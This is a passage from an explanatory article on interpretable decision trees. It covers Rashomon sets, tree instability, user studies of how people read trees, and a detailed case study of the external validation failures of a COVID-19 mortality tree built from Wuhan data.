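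Focusing on the worst leaf can reduce overall accuracy. On the COMPAS data, Němeček and colleagues' tree was less than 65% accurate, while a CART tree of the same depth was close to 67% and XGBoost slightly above 68%. They can recover most of the loss by training a separate XGBoost model for the cases in each leaf. Across their benchmark, the combined model was at most 2.76 percentage points less accurate than XGBoost alone. But the tree then explains a prediction only if the XGBoost model in the leaf agrees with it. The later version of their paper, *Improving the Usefulness of Decision Trees as Explanations*, calls the combined model "partially interpretable".

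A higher score for the worst leaf doesn't always help the people in it. Suppose two neighbouring leaves of 100 people each predict "will reoffend", and one is 55% accurate while the other is 95% accurate. Merging them gives one leaf that is 75% accurate, so the worst score rises by 20 points although nobody's prediction has changed. The original tree was more informative for someone in the 55% group. Němeček and colleagues merge neighbouring leaves of the same class, and note that this often improves the score.

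Chance also affects the worst leaf's score. If 16 leaves each have a true accuracy of 80% and 50 test cases, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 70% on average. Developers should therefore print every leaf's accuracy and number of test cases.

### In defence of the whole path

A condition on the path that isn't needed for the decision is still true, and the computer did check it. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev accept that a path gives a logically correct rule, and object only that the rule is longer than necessary. An auditor who wants to trace the computation needs the whole path, but a sufficient reason is better for a customer who wants to know which facts were enough for the decision.

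Whether a condition is idle also depends on what the tree outputs. Suppose 1% of emails from known senders are spam, compared with 20% of those from unknown senders with fewer than two links. The original email tree classifies both groups as legitimate, so the sender is idle for the second group. If the tree outputs the risk of spam instead, the sender is not idle, because the two groups get different risks. Even when the tree outputs only a class, the sender affects how much a reader should trust that classification.

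Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means short explanations, people should not call decision trees interpretable. That seems too strong for small trees, where a reader can compare all the paths and a program can mark the redundant conditions almost instantly. The conclusion is more convincing for long paths. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev expect that most people would fail to find the shorter explanations by inspection, but they measured redundancy with software and did not test readers.

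For the heart disease tree, a program could show the doctor all 19 conditions and mark the ten or more that the prediction doesn't need. The error rate shown with the prediction should still be for patients who meet all 19, because patients who meet only the conditions in the sufficient reason may belong to other leaves with different error rates.

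## Would an equally accurate tree tell a different story?

Even when a person understands every path in a tree, the tree could often have looked different. Removing a few training cases can change the first question, which determines the groups that all later questions divide.

### How two emails can change a tree

Suppose a filter learns from 100 emails. Unknown senders usually include several links, so the two features give the same classification for 91 of the emails.

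| | Spam | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown sender, two or more links | 40 | 5 |
| Unknown sender, fewer than two links | 3 | 2 |
| Known sender, two or more links | 2 | 2 |
| Known sender, fewer than two links | 5 | 41 |

A tree that flags unknown senders makes 14 errors, and one that flags emails with at least two links makes 15. Splitting on the sender also gives the lower Gini impurity (0.241 compared with 0.255), so CART makes that split first. A further split on links would not correct any errors, so pruning removes it. A reader of the finished tree might conclude that links don't matter.

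If we delete two of the three spam emails that came from unknown senders and had fewer than two links, the sender tree still makes 14 errors, but the links tree makes 13 and has the lower impurity. CART then splits on links and pruning removes the question about the sender, so a reader might conclude that the sender doesn't matter.

The two features carry nearly the same information, so whichever comes first leaves little for the other to add. In a larger tree, changing the first question also affects the questions below it, because the algorithm is then splitting different groups of cases. Optimal search doesn't prevent this, because it returns the tree with the lowest objective value even if the next-best tree made only one more error.

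### Breiman's many good models

Breiman (2001) found the same instability in experiments. After removing a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same events.

Other kinds of models show the same effect. With 30 features, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear regression, and many of the equations may fit within 1% of the best. As an illustration, Breiman printed three such equations that used 14 features between them, with only one feature appearing in more than one equation. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

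One of his remedies was to average many competing models, which makes predictions more stable and often more accurate. But averaging trees produces an ensemble, which gives up the single readable tree. The alternative is to list the competing trees and compare them.

### Listing every good tree

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, use the same score *R*(*t*) as OSDT and GOSDT, the share of training cases that a tree *t* misclassifies plus λ for each leaf. If *t*\* is the tree with the lowest score, the Rashomon set contains every tree for which

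*R*(*t*) ≤ (1 + ε) × *R*(*t*\*).

The user chooses the margin ε. For the 100 emails and λ = 0.02, the sender tree scores 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18 and the links tree scores 0.19. If ε is 0.1, the limit is 0.198 and the set contains only these two trees, because any tree with three leaves scores at least 0.20. If ε is 0.05, the limit is 0.189 and only the sender tree qualifies. An analyst who chooses a narrow margin may therefore never see the links tree.

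Xin and colleagues' program, TreeFARMS, finds the whole set in four steps:

1. Run GOSDT to find the lowest score, and multiply it by 1 + ε to get the limit.
2. Search again, discarding a partial tree only if no completion of it could meet the limit. Switch off the shortcuts that are safe only in a search for a single best tree.
3. For each group of cases, store the good subtrees in bundles that share the same score.
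4. Combine the left and right bundles whose scores add up to no more than the limit.

The bundles save a lot of computation. In one of Xin and colleagues' examples, a split has five possible subtrees on the left and three on the right, which makes 15 combinations. The left subtrees have only three different scores and the right subtrees only two, so the program checks six sums.

Their version of the COMPAS data has 6,907 people and 12 yes-or-no features. In *TimberTrek*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2022) also used TreeFARMS on COMPAS data to demonstrate a program for browsing the trees. The number of trees depends heavily on the settings.

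| λ | Margin ε | Trees in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 1,365 |
| 0.01 | 10% | About 265,000 |
| 0.005 | 15% | About 1,000,000,000,000 |

TreeFARMS found the 265,000 trees in about three seconds. Some trees in these sets make identical predictions and differ only in the order of their questions, so the counts overstate the number of different classifiers. Some datasets have few good trees. For a dataset of votes in the US Congress, Xin and colleagues found only one tree within 15% of the best score.

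The counts can also be too low, because the 12 features allow splits on age only at 21, 23, 26 and 46. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *ArborEnum*, introduced the first exact method that uses the order of numerical values, which makes it practical to consider far more thresholds. They found that a coarse choice of thresholds can miss many good trees, important features and conflicts between the trees' predictions.

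Larger problems take much longer. TreeFARMS needed more than an hour for a credit dataset with 17 yes-or-no features. Babbar and colleagues therefore extended SPLIT to find approximate Rashomon sets. Their program, RESPLIT, uses SPLIT's search for the upper part of each tree and TreeFARMS for the small subtrees below. On the bicycle rental data, it computed ten sets in 194 seconds, while the full method took about four hours. On two of six datasets, only 53% and 60% of the trees it returned truly belonged to the set, but at least 93% came within 0.01 of qualifying.

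*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer approximation that is faster still and regularly recovers almost the whole set. The method in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists trees from best to worst, so a user can stop after the first thousand.

### What the good trees disagree about

More than half of Wang and colleagues' 1,365 COMPAS trees split first on prior crimes, and all of them use prior crimes somewhere. Only 33 use neither age nor sex. Those 33 show that a good tree needs neither feature, but someone who read only one of the other 1,332 might think it needs at least one.

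Xin and colleagues also measured how much each tree relies on each feature, using a form of permutation importance. They shuffled the feature's values and divided the tree's new score by its original score. A result of 1 means the tree doesn't rely on the feature. In the email example, the sender tree's reliance is about 3 for the sender and 1 for links, while the links tree's reliance is 1 for the sender and about 2.8 for links.

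They then found the least and the most that any tree in the set relied on each feature. In the COMPAS data, features about prior crimes were very important to some trees. In a survey about whether drivers would accept a coupon for a bar, two features that record how often people go to bars were the most important to every good tree, so a reader would learn much the same thing from any of them.

These ranges can mislead when features overlap. Every tree in the set needs one of the two email features, but each feature has a minimum of 1, which suggests that a good tree can do without it. The COMPAS data have the same kind of overlap because four yes-or-no features record the number of prior crimes. Shuffling related features together would show whether the trees need the group.

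Models of different types can vary just as much in which features they rely on. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* compares several on credit data from FICO, a US credit-scoring company. Boosted trees were 72.3% accurate and logistic regression 73.1%. Shuffling an external risk score raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% but that of logistic regression by only 2%. Shuffling the share of available credit already in use raised their losses by 3% and 23%, respectively.

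### Why a split is not a cause

Critics can reasonably conclude that the story a reader takes from one tree is partly arbitrary. Breiman made this argument against statisticians who read causes from a fitted model, because two models could fit the same data equally well and lead to different conclusions about nature. Rudin agrees and recommends studying causes with methods that don't depend on any single model. Xin and colleagues warn that TreeFARMS's trees "should not be interpreted as causal".

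This problem would remain even if we found only one good tree. In the late 1970s, Breiman studied delays in Colorado's criminal courts and showed a group of judges a large tree. One split separated District N, where cases took longer. As he left, he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

The split on District N did not show that its judges were slower. Suppose complex cases take 12 months and simple ones take four in every district. If 60% of District N's cases are complex, compared with 20% elsewhere, its cases average 8.8 months and those elsewhere average 5.6. A tree without a feature for complexity could then split on the district even if its judges worked as fast as the others.

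### Choosing among good trees

Rudin and other proponents of Rashomon sets see having many good trees as mainly an advantage. Developers often learn what experts want only after showing them a model. With a standard algorithm, they then have to add a constraint and train again, but if they have the whole set, they can filter it for trees that are smaller, treat groups more equally, or never predict a lower risk for someone with more prior crimes. An outsider could also use the set to check a company's claim that no fairer tree is equally accurate, although the answer would hold only for the features and limits used in the search.

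TimberTrek supports this kind of filtering. Wang and colleagues describe a fictional data scientist who uses it to select one of the 33 COMPAS trees without age or sex, but they did not test whether real users choose better trees with the program. A tree without age or sex may still use features that act as proxies for them.

This argument is strongest when developers can measure what they want, such as the number of leaves or the cost of collecting the features. Even then, the tree that measures best out of a large set can look better than it is. Suppose that for each of 1,000 trees, the error rates for two groups truly differ by five percentage points, and each measurement of that difference has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. If the errors are independent, the fairest-looking tree will appear to have a difference of only about 1.8 points. Similar trees make similar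 errors, so the effect is usually smaller in practice, but developers should measure the chosen tree's fairness again on new cases.

Choosing a tree because it seems plausible is riskier. A large set may contain one tree that agrees with an expert's belief and another that contradicts it. The expert's preference for the first is not evidence for the belief, because both trees fit the data about equally well. The Colorado judge could have picked a tree that split on District N and felt even more certain. Expert knowledge is a good reason to prefer a tree if that knowledge comes from other evidence, such as a clinical trial or a known fault in the records. Developers should write down the expert's requirements and the reasons for them before anyone looks at the trees.

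### Checks before relying on one tree

The simplest check is to retrain the tree on resampled data. The developer draws as many cases as the original dataset contains, allowing repeats, and grows a new tree. After doing this a few hundred times, the developer reports how often each feature appears at the root and how often it appears anywhere in the tree. For the 100 emails, the sender split makes fewer errors in about 56% of these samples, the links split makes fewer in about 31%, and the two tie in the rest. Someone who saw these figures probably wouldn't dismiss links as irrelevant.

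Developers should count similar thresholds together, since splits at ages 26 and 27 mean almost the same thing, and should not treat a change in the order of the questions as a new set of rules. In *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation*, Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues (2025) measure the distance between trees by comparing their rules and predictions, ignoring the order of the questions. They designed this measure for random forests, but it would also suit a collection of retrained trees.

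Resampling shows how unstable the training procedure is, but it finds few of the good trees. On the COMPAS data, retraining CART on random samples found about 45 members of the Rashomon set per second, compared with 87,500 for TreeFARMS. Developers should therefore also compute the Rashomon set if the dataset is small enough, and report the range of each feature's importance across its trees.

Enumeration is limited because it takes the training data as given. Xin and colleagues prove that if a share *q* of the cases is removed, the new best tree is still in the original set as long as ε is at least 2*q*/*R*(*t*\*). With a best score of 0.4, a margin of 5% covers the removal of any 1% of the cases. To allow for larger changes, the Rashomon Importance Distribution computes a Rashomon set for each of many resampled datasets. RESPLIT speeds up this calculation. For COMPAS, it took 18 seconds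 instead of 152, and the importance values had a correlation of 1.0 with those from the full sets.

Finally, developers can count how many of the good trees agree on each case. The two email trees classify nine of the 100 emails differently, so the outcome for those nine depends on which tree is used. If the trees classified defendants instead, a court would have good reason to want to know which nine were affected.

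## Do people understand trees and notice their errors?

A printed tree is useful only if people read it correctly, and researchers often assume they do. For example, *Unsupervised dense random survival forests identify interpretable patient profiles with heterogeneous treatment benefit* (2026) calls it straightforward for clinicians to judge whether a tree agrees with clinical reasoning. Experiments suggest that people can usually follow a short path, but they may not notice when the prediction at its end is wrong.

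### Three abilities

When people call a model interpretable, they may be promising any of three abilities.

| Ability | Example with the email tree |
|---|---|
| Predicting the model's output | An email with five links from an unknown sender will go to spam |
| Describing its rule | It flags only emails from unknown senders that have at least two links |
| Noticing a wrong prediction | An email with forty links from a known sender may come from a hijacked account |

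A reader can predict one output by following a single path, but has to look at the whole tree to describe the tree's overall rule. Noticing a wrong prediction also takes knowledge from outside the tree. A reader may check every step for the hijacked account, find that the computer followed the rules, and still accept a wrong prediction.

Predicting a model's output is the easiest ability to test, but people can do it well without understanding the model. If a model is right 90% of the time, a participant who knows the true answers can predict 90% of its outputs by giving those answers, without looking at its rules. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) prevents this by balancing the cases the model gets right and wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong cases, the same participant would score only 50%.

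### Following a path in a small tree

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) ran the most detailed study of trees, *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* They asked 69 researchers, university staff and students about trees with three to eleven leaves that sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds. Everyone did the first task in the table, and 52 of them did the rest.

| Task | Correct answers |
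|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 96.0% |
| Say which features must change, and which must stay the same, to reach another class | 87.7% |
| Find an unusual property of a few members of a class | 72.8% |

In the hardest task, respondents had to spot an unusual property in a tree. For example, a tree might put most birds in one leaf and flightless birds in another, and the unusual property would be flightlessness. Experts in data mining were right 89% of the time and students 64%, though the two groups did equally well at checking statements. So someone who can follow a tree's rules may still have trouble learning something new from it.

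The high score for classification may partly reflect participants' knowledge of animals. A person who sees that an animal produces milk can answer "mammal" without reading the tree. Piltaver and colleagues chose a familiar subject so that differences in knowledge wouldn't distort the results, but this makes it harder to tell whether participants read the tree or relied on what they already knew.

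The time people took depended most on how far down the tree they had to read. In the classification task, reading one level deeper significantly increased the time in 13 of 18 comparisons. More leaves also slowed people down, mainly when the question wasn't trivial. Splits with three or four branches instead of two had a similar effect. None of these properties clearly changed the number of correct answers, perhaps because all the trees were small.

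When respondents rated the difficulty of whole trees, the average rating correlated most strongly with the number of leaves (0.97), followed by depth (0.57) and the number of branches per split (0.17). These correlations come from only 11 trees, but they fit Lipton's point that following one path and understanding the whole model are different tasks.

Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most common cases near the top of the tree. In the email tree, asking about the sender first classifies four of the ten emails after one question, so a reader needs an average of 1.6 questions per email. The equivalent tree that asks about links first classifies three emails after one question, and the average is 1.7. The difference is small here, but it could be large in a tree where one early question classifies most cases.

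### Tables, diagrams and charts

The format of a set of rules can affect how easily people use it. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, trees and rules using credit decisions. Business students classified cases, checked whether a statement was consistent with a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded the students' accuracy, speed and confidence. The students did best overall with decision tables, in which each case matches exactly one entry.

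This doesn't prove that tables are always better than trees, because none of the students had used any of the formats before and the model had only two classes. A table also needs room for every combination of conditions that matters, so it may become unwieldy sooner than a tree. Piltaver and colleagues describe another study from 2011, in which 50 students compared pairs of models and found trees easier to understand than rules. That study measured the students' opinions, not whether they could use the models.

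Charts can help people follow individual paths through a tree. In *Constructing Explainable Classifiers from the Start*, Estivill-Castro, Gilmore and Hexel (2022) asked 104 online participants with degrees and jobs in science or technology whether a given case would reach a particular leaf. One group saw an ordinary tree diagram and a table of the case's features. The other saw a parallel coordinates chart, which has one vertical axis per feature and shows the case as a line crossing each axis at its value. The chart highlighted the range that each split on the path allowed, so participants only had to check whether the line stayed inside the ranges.

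The group with the tree diagram answered 77.5% of the questions correctly, while the group with the chart answered 86.7% correctly and took about a quarter as long. Some of this advantage may not come from the use of parallel coordinates, because the chart displayed only the path in question, while the other group had to find that path in the whole tree. A plain list of the path's conditions next to the case's values might have helped as much.

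The 77.5% is also surprisingly low, since guessing between yes and no would give about 50%, and Piltaver's respondents classified animals almost perfectly. This may be because the animal trees mostly used yes-or-no questions about familiar things, while the online participants had to compare measurements of wines, seeds and patients with numerical thresholds. People may also have been less careful online. Educated readers can therefore make many mistakes even when just following a path.

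### What slows readers down

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studied which kinds of complexity make an explanation hardest to read. It used rule sets instead of trees, but any tree can be rewritten as a rule set. The rules recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check a given one, or say whether changing one fact would change the answer.

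New concepts slowed people down most. For example, a rule set might define "suspicious" as "from an unknown sender and sent at night" and then use that word in several rules. Each additional concept added about six seconds to the average response time, while each additional line of rules added about one second. Repeating the same condition in several rules made no significant difference. This is mildly encouraging for trees, because writing a tree as rules repeats the root condition in every rule.

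The comparison is a little biased against concepts, because participants had to work out every concept to get the answer but could skip most of the extra lines. The concepts were also new to all the participants. A doctor who already knows what "hypertensive" means should find the term easier to use than a list of blood pressure readings. Still, when developers shorten a tree by inventing a combined feature, readers have to learn that feature.

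People were faster when a concept was written out inside the rules than when they had to look up its name in a separate definition, by about 8 seconds for meals and 13 for medicines. Questions about changing a fact were harder than questions about predicting a recommendation, and people got more of them wrong. None of the kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules mainly slowed people down. But they also excluded people who failed the practice questions and analysed only 367 of the 900 they recruited, so the results describe people who could already use such rules.

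### Trees too large to hold in mind

The rule sets in that experiment had at most ten lines of rules, besides the definitions, while trees from real data often have far more leaves. In *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, Di Castro and Bertini (2019) trained trees to imitate black-box models. The closest imitations averaged 13 nodes (splits and leaves) for a simple dataset of flowers and 319 for one about demographics. For credit data, a tree needed 353 nodes to match one model perfectly. When limited to a depth of six, the tree had 111 nodes and still agreed with the model on 94% of cases. But if each split has two branches, a tree of that size has 56 leaves, more than a person can keep in mind.

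Their program lets users collapse branches and see how much agreement they lose. Five users with machine learning experience tried it, and all could read the rules for classifying the flowers. Two spent almost an hour on the credit data and drew many conclusions from it. That is encouraging for analysts who have the time, but a loan officer can't spend an hour on the model before each decision.

In *Re-interpreting rules interpretability*, Adilova, Kamp and colleagues (2023) shorten large models by merging similar rules that make the same prediction. For example, if one rule flags emails from unknown senders with two to four links and another flags those with six to nine, the program might merge them into "unknown sender, two to nine links". If a third rule classifies emails with five links as legitimate, the merged rule is wrong about those emails. The user chooses how many such exceptions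 to allow. The table shows the results with the loosest setting.

| Data | Original rules | After merging | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foetal heart records, three classes | 109 | 54 | 90% |
| Foetal heart records, ten classes | 202 | 139 | 85% |
| Home loans | 384 | 158 | 73% |

Some merged rules are very informative. For the three-class heart records, a slightly stricter setting produced a one-condition rule that applied to about half of the training cases and agreed with the tree on 97% of them. But the full list at that setting still had 64 rules with 415 conditions.

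Adilova and colleagues intend the merged rules to describe the original model, which still makes the predictions. The rules are therefore a post-hoc explanation of a model that was supposed to be interpretable by itself, and Rudin's objection to such explanations applies. Someone who reads the merged rules for home loans will be wrong about the model in roughly a quarter of cases. The program does let users trace each merged rule back to the originals and see its exceptions, which a black box would not allow. Adilova and colleagues did not test their displays on users. Where a much smaller tree is nearly as accurate, using that tree from the start would be simpler.

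### Clear models and missed mistakes

None of the reading tasks above required people to decide whether a prediction was wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which adds a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Some saw these amounts and others saw only the model's prediction. The model used either two features or eight, but everyone saw all eight features of each apartment and, with rare exceptions, the same predictions.

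As expected, people were best at predicting the output of the clear model with two features. But they didn't follow it more closely than the black box with eight features, even though participants in the first experiment said they had more confidence in the clear model. On ordinary apartments, people would have made more accurate estimates by copying the model.

A more worrying result involved an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its price was much too high. People who could see the model's workings, including the $350,000, gave estimates closer to this price than people who saw a black box. The researchers invented the apartment, so it has no true price, but people without a model gave lower estimates. A second experiment with prices typical of the whole United States gave the same result.

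Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with a clear model corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment was unusual, and the clear model's disadvantage essentially disappeared. Distraction is therefore a plausible explanation, and both remedies would be easy to use with other models.

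### What may carry over to trees

A tree would probably not make the same mistake about the apartment. It predicts the average price of the training cases in a leaf, so it cannot keep adding $350,000 for every bathroom. A path also shows fewer numbers than a linear model with eight features, so the reader should have more attention left for the case itself.

However, a path can distract readers from the feature that matters. In the email tree, the path for a known sender doesn't include links, so a reader who checks only the path won't see that the email has forty of them. Checking that the sender is known may also make the reader trust the result more. This is a guess, since the apartment experiments didn't include trees, but it is a reason for developers to show the whole case beside the path and flag unusual values that the path doesn't use.

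Trees can also show how often each leaf was wrong, but this helps only if readers use it. In another experiment by Estivill-Castro and colleagues, participants estimated the accuracy of eight trees and picked the leaf most in need of improvement. Colouring each node by its mix of classes made people faster but not significantly more accurate. In *HIVE*, people believed wrong predictions from a tree of image prototypes almost as often as correct ones.

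### Students, online workers and experts

Most of these participants were students or low-paid online workers, and nothing bad happened if they were wrong. Online workers also earn more per hour if they finish sooner. Doctors have more reason to be careful, because misreading a tree may harm a patient. Experts also know more about the cases and could catch errors that a layperson would miss. But expertise doesn't guarantee caution. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of clinical decision support in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also made people rely too much on the system.

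Some recent medical studies are closer to real use, but they don't show whether experts notice a tree's errors. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) uses a decision tree, but compares a chat assistant with a dashboard for presenting post-hoc explanations of it. In *Visually guided classification trees for analyzing chronic patients* (2020), Soguero-Ruiz, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues let clinicians choose a tree's splits using charts. Clinicians who build a tree this way may understand it well, but their colleagues still have to read it without that experience.

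*Interpretable Multimodal Zero-Shot ECG Diagnosis via Structured Clinical Knowledge Alignment* (2025) describes a more relevant test, although its model is not a tree. Two physicians saw heart traces and the model's written observations, but not its final prediction or the correct diagnosis. The researchers tested whether the observations would mislead the physicians when the model was wrong.

A similar test for trees would give some doctors the tree and its prediction, and others only the prediction. If doctors caught 50% of errors without the tree and 60% with it, each group would have to judge about 385 wrong predictions for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number would be higher if the same few doctors judged them all. If the tree were wrong 10% of the time and the researchers chose cases at random, each group would have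 to review about 3,850 cases. Deliberately including more errors would reduce that number, but might make doctors more suspicious than they are in ordinary work.

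## How have readable trees fared in hospitals?

Two well-documented medical trees, both short enough to memorise, have had very different results. One predicted deaths from COVID-19 and did poorly at most of the hospitals that tested it. The other helps doctors decide which children with a head injury can safely skip a scan, and it has passed every large test since 2009. The evidence comes mainly from external validation, which means testing a finished model on cases from a different place or time than its training data.

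### Three blood tests in Wuhan

In early 2020, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning-based model for survival prediction in patients with severe COVID-19*, looked for a quick way to identify the patients most likely to die. They used records from Tongji Hospital in Wuhan, with 84 features per patient. A boosted ensemble ranked the features, and they added them in that order until another one no longer improved the predictions. This left three: lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged tissue releases; C-reactive protein (CRP), a sign of inflammation; and lymphocytes as a percentage of white blood cells. They then trained a single tree, which has four rules:

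- If LDH is 365 units per litre or more, the patient will die.
- If LDH is lower and CRP is below 41.2 mg per litre, the patient will survive.
- If LDH is lower, CRP is at least 41.2 and lymphocytes are above 14.7%, the patient will survive.
- If LDH is lower, CRP is at least 41.2 and lymphocytes are 14.7% or less, the patient will die.

A doctor would find little to object to here, since all three measures plausibly reflect how ill a patient is.

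The final article, *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, reports predicting mortality with over 90% accuracy more than ten days ahead. Yan's team had data on 485 patients and used 375 to develop the model and 110 to test it. The tree predicted all 13 deaths in the test group and raised three false alarms. That is impressive, but a tree that catches only 80% of deaths on average would still catch all 13 about one time in 18.

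### A thousand other trees from the same data

Other researchers soon reanalysed the published data. The original tree was trained on a random 70% of the 351 development patients with all three measurements. The reanalysis repeated the training with 1,000 random splits and tested each new tree on the same 110 patients. In the table, precision is the share of predicted deaths that occurred, and recall is the share of actual deaths that the tree predicted.

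| Deaths | Published tree | Average of 1,000 trees | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.52–0.81 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.62–1.00 |

The published tree matches the best result on both measures. The worst tree trained in the same way missed five of the 13 deaths. Predictions of survival varied much less from tree to tree.

In their preprint, Yan and colleagues say they chose the tree that did best on held-out development patients. This choice makes the accuracy on those patients look too high, but it doesn't explain the result on the separate test patients, which may have been luck. Trees are unstable, and with so few deaths among the test patients, a small shift in a threshold can change the recall a lot.

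### Results at other hospitals

Makhija, Bhatia and colleagues tested the tree at two hospitals in New Delhi (*Challenges in the application of a mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, 2021). Chatterjee, Wilmink and colleagues applied it to published data on Dutch hospital patients and French intensive-care patients (*Improving and Externally Validating Mortality Prediction Models for COVID-19*, 2022).

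| Patients | Deaths the tree predicted | Survivors it recognised | Death predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan test group | 13 of 13 | 94 of 97 | 13 of 16 |
| New Delhi | 22 of 25 | 62 of 95 | 22 of 55 |
| Netherlands | 53 of 61 | 97 of 244 | 53 of 200 |
| French intensive care | 39 of 42 | 13 of 74 | 39 of 100 |

The Dutch and French counts are reconstructions. Chatterjee and colleagues label the tree's figures "sensitivity" and "specificity", but the figures are consistent with the AUCs and patient numbers they report only if read as the proportions of survival predictions and death predictions that were correct.

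In all three countries, the tree still predicted most of the deaths, but it also predicted death for many patients who survived. In French intensive care, it predicted death for 100 of 116 patients, which is almost no help to a doctor choosing among them.

A similar confusion of measures probably explains why the Indian and Dutch results seem to conflict. Makhija and colleagues concluded that the tree predicted deaths well and survival badly in India, the opposite of the Dutch conclusion, and suggested genetic differences as one possible reason. But they reported the percentage of deaths and of survivals that the tree predicted correctly, whereas the Dutch conclusion fits the percentage of death and survival predictions that were correct. By the second measure, survival predictions were right 95% of the time in India and 92% in the Netherlands, and death predictions 40% and 27%. The pattern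 is then the same in both countries, leaving only a modest difference in size that genetics might explain.

Some of the false alarms may be less serious than they look. In New Delhi, the tree correctly classified 21 of 23 survivors with mild illness but only 10 of 30 with severe illness. The severely ill survivors needed hospital care, and some may have survived because they received it. However, the tree did worst on severe cases, and those are the patients a hospital with too few beds has to choose among.

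Galanter, Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting clinical outcomes among hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, tested the tree in Chicago, where its AUC was 0.69. The average LDH there was 386, compared with 274 in the Wuhan data, so the tree's first split, at 365, led directly to a prediction of death for many patients. More than a quarter of the Chicago patients with an LDH measurement were above that threshold, but only about 11% of all the hospital's COVID-19 patients died. The tree also did poorly in London, where the average LDH was 395.

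Another model from Wuhan, a logistic regression on age, LDH and CRP, reached an AUC of 0.89 in Chicago. Part of its advantage over the tree comes from the measure, because AUC favours graded risks over yes-or-no answers. Age also matters, since Chatterjee and colleagues found that age alone had an AUC of 0.78 on the Dutch data, compared with 0.63 for the tree. In the Wuhan data, the median age was 70 among patients who died and 51 among survivors.

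A reader could have noticed that the tree didn't include age, a good reason to ask for a comparison with age before using the rules.

Yan and colleagues warned in the preprint that their model might change with different data and called for larger studies at several hospitals. *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which published the tree, later printed critical tests and a reply under the title *External validation demonstrates limited clinical utility of the interpretable mortality prediction model* (2021).

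### Faults that the rules don't reveal

The most important fault is that the tree learnt from each patient's last blood sample, although most patients gave several during their stay. That sample could come from the final days of a patient who died, when organs were already failing, or from shortly before discharge for one who recovered. The tree therefore learnt to distinguish dying patients from recovered ones, which is easier than predicting at admission who will die. For three patients in the preprint's data, the blood results even arrived one or two days after the outcome.

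Ferreira (2022), in *Time-to-event assessment for the discovery of the proper prognostic value*, compared first and last samples from the same Wuhan data, dividing patients at the median value of each measure. Of the patients with lower LDH in their first sample, 9.4% died, compared with none of those with lower LDH in their last. For CRP, the figures were 6.5% and zero. A low value at admission is therefore a less reliable sign that a patient will survive than a low value in the last sample.

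Yan and colleagues also tested the tree on earlier samples, and it was 90% accurate across all 1,523 complete samples from the development patients. This is better evidence than the last samples alone, but most of these samples came from the same people whose last samples had trained the tree, and patients with long stays counted many times. A doctor deciding whom to admit has only the first sample, so the most relevant test would have been accuracy on first samples from new patients. The first day may also not be the most informative time to measure LDH. *Serum Lactate Dehydrogenase Level One Week after Admission Is the Strongest Predictor*, a study of a Japanese registry, found that the measurement after a week predicted outcomes best.

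The second fault is the high share of deaths among the development patients. *Severity and mortality prediction models to triage Indian COVID-19 patients* (Bhatia, Makhija and colleagues, 2022) reports that 174 of the 375 died, or 46%. In the test group, 12% died. Tongji Hospital took in most of Wuhan's severe cases, and outcomes were not yet available for most of the more than 3,000 patients in its database.

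A tree trained on data with a high share of deaths will predict death too often where a smaller share of patients die. For example, if 55% of the training patients in a leaf died, the tree predicts death for every patient in that leaf. If the overall share of deaths then falls from 45% to 12% and nothing else changes, only about 17% of the patients in that leaf will die, but the tree will still predict death for all of them.

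The training set was also small. After the random split, it contained 245 patients, 110 of whom died. The rules alone don't show this, but the original figure printed the number of patients in each leaf, so a careful reader could have seen it.

Finally, two common methods of measuring LDH give different results for the same blood. The normal range is 135 to 250 with one method and 240 to 480 with the other, so a result of 365 units per litre is far above normal by the first and in the middle of the normal range by the second. Makhija and colleagues used the second method and had to convert their results, because Yan's team had most likely used the first. A hospital that copied the printed threshold without checking which method its laboratory used could have predicted death for patients with normal LDH.

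Missing measurements were another problem. Only 120 of the 841 patients in New Delhi had all the measurements the tree needs, and in Chicago, 30% of the patients used to test the tree lacked at least one. If doctors order these tests mainly for patients who worry them, patients with complete measurements are not typical of everyone admitted, and the tree's results on them are weak evidence of how it would perform on the rest.

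### Was the tree unusually bad?

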